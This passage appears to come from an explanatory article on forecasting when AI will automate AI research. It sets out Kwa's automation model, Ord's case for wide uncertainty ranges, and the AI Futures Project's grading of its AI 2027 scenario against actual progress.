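L is human labour, C is computing power, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and S is software efficiency. Better software and more computing power raise f, and people then concentrate on the remaining tasks. When f rises from 50% to 99%, there is 50 times as much labour for each remaining task. With Kwa's values for α, which measures how much extra labour helps, this produces only about 1.5 to 4 times as much research output.

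The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once software is 100 times more efficient, a given research effort produces about a quarter as much growth as before if β is 0.3, and a hundredth as much if β is 1. β and the steepness of the automation curve affect the result most.

Kwa's median for 99% automation is 2032, even though he made several conservative assumptions, such as that AI never automates all of the research. The date would move past 2036 only if both main inputs were unfavourable. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

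This is some reassurance that the AI Futures Project's dates don't depend entirely on one questionable input. But Kwa built the model in about 15 hours, and its inputs are educated guesses, partly taken from other timelines models. He wanted to test it on data from before 2026, but AI did so little AI research before 2025 that there is almost no historical data on the model's main effect.

### How wide should a range be?

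Ord argues for much wider ranges than these models give. His 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. He points out that well-informed people from different fields still disagree strongly. Anyone with a narrow range must therefore think their peers are very unlikely to see things more clearly, even though the peers will be right about half the time.

He adds that even people with a reputation for short timelines have wide ranges. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for TED-AI was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord converted this forecast into US presidential terms, which gave 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later ones. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

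Ord also warns against naming a single year. Most people treat it as a deadline, and if the predicted event hasn't happened by then, they may dismiss both the forecaster and the wider concern. He expects this to happen to some extent with 2027.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project felt somewhat more confident and thought its methods and evidence had improved. Kokotajlo's interval for the automated coder, an easier milestone than TED-AI, was little more than three years long. But his forecasts and Lifland's had not moved closer together, even though the two have almost the same information and work on the same model. When a reader pointed this out, Lifland agreed that it was somewhat concerning. Their disagreement supports Ord's argument because it is within a single team.

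The ranges differ in width partly because they are conditional on different things. Kwa sets aside a wall or a deliberate slowdown, and the AI Futures Project's August forecasts exclude slowdowns, but Ord's range has to include both. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a wall or a slowdown, and a 90% chance of superhuman AI researchers by 2036 if neither happens. The overall chance by 2036 could be as low as 63%, so a narrow conditional range is compatible with a wide unconditional one.

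A very wide range isn't always the safe choice. If AGI arrives in 2030, a narrow forecast that gave that year a 20% chance deserves five times as much credit as a wide one that gave it 4%. The median of a wide forecast also moves later quickly as years pass without AGI. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. If the later half of his range is roughly lognormal, five years without it would move his median from 2038 to about 2044, even if he learned nothing else. A critic might mistake the six-year shift for a failed prediction, although it would follow directly from Ord's original range.

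### What a record can show

None of these milestones has arrived, so no one can yet say whether the ranges were well calibrated. The first arrival will not settle the question, because a forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the outcome only half the time still has a 50% chance of being right on any one question. Over ten independent questions, that forecaster would have only about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right, but AI milestones are too few and too closely linked for such a test.

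The same problem affects claims about old forecasts. The AI Futures Project thinks predictions based on comparing computers with the brain have a "surprisingly good track record". Since 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil has forecast human-level AI by 2029, and since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given 2028 as his median. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and by 1999 he had changed this to 2040. Of these dates, only 2010 has passed, and that prediction was wrong.

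Short-term forecasts can provide some of the missing evidence, especially when they cover quantities that the long-term forecast depends on. In 2022 Lifland found that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress on MATH and MMLU, which test mathematics and general knowledge. He moved his median for AGI from 2060 to 2050. Computing power and algorithms have also improved faster than Davidson assumed in his takeoff model, and updating those inputs moves its date for AGI from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

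The grading of *AI 2027* is the most systematic attempt of this kind. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that real progress was roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and how they averaged them. They also estimated that a 75% pace leads to an automated coder in mid-2027, which implies that the scenario itself reaches one about 20 months after April 2025. At 90% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive around February 2027, and at 70%, around the end of August 2027.

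Some of the grades are hard to interpret. The measured pace for AI's speed-up of research was especially low, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. The worst miss was public awareness of AI, which had not risen in the survey the group used, but one reader pointed out that this has no bearing on how fast AI improves. The scenario correctly predicted that coding would become more automated in early 2026, but its prediction that China would consolidate its AI projects by the middle of the year had apparently not come true.

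The grading also covers only the early, slower part of the *AI 2027* scenario. Dividing the remaining time by the pace so far assumes that any later acceleration will fall short of the scenario by the same proportion. If AI speeds up its own development less than *AI 2027* supposed, dates projected from the early pace will be too soon.

Forecasts made now could test that more directly. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said he would treat fourfold growth in AI revenue during 2026 as evidence for earlier dates, and twofold growth or less as evidence for later ones. He also thought benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts forecast what the time horizon would be at the end of 2026. Such forecasts can be checked within months, and a person or panel can make enough of them to build a record before AGI arrives.
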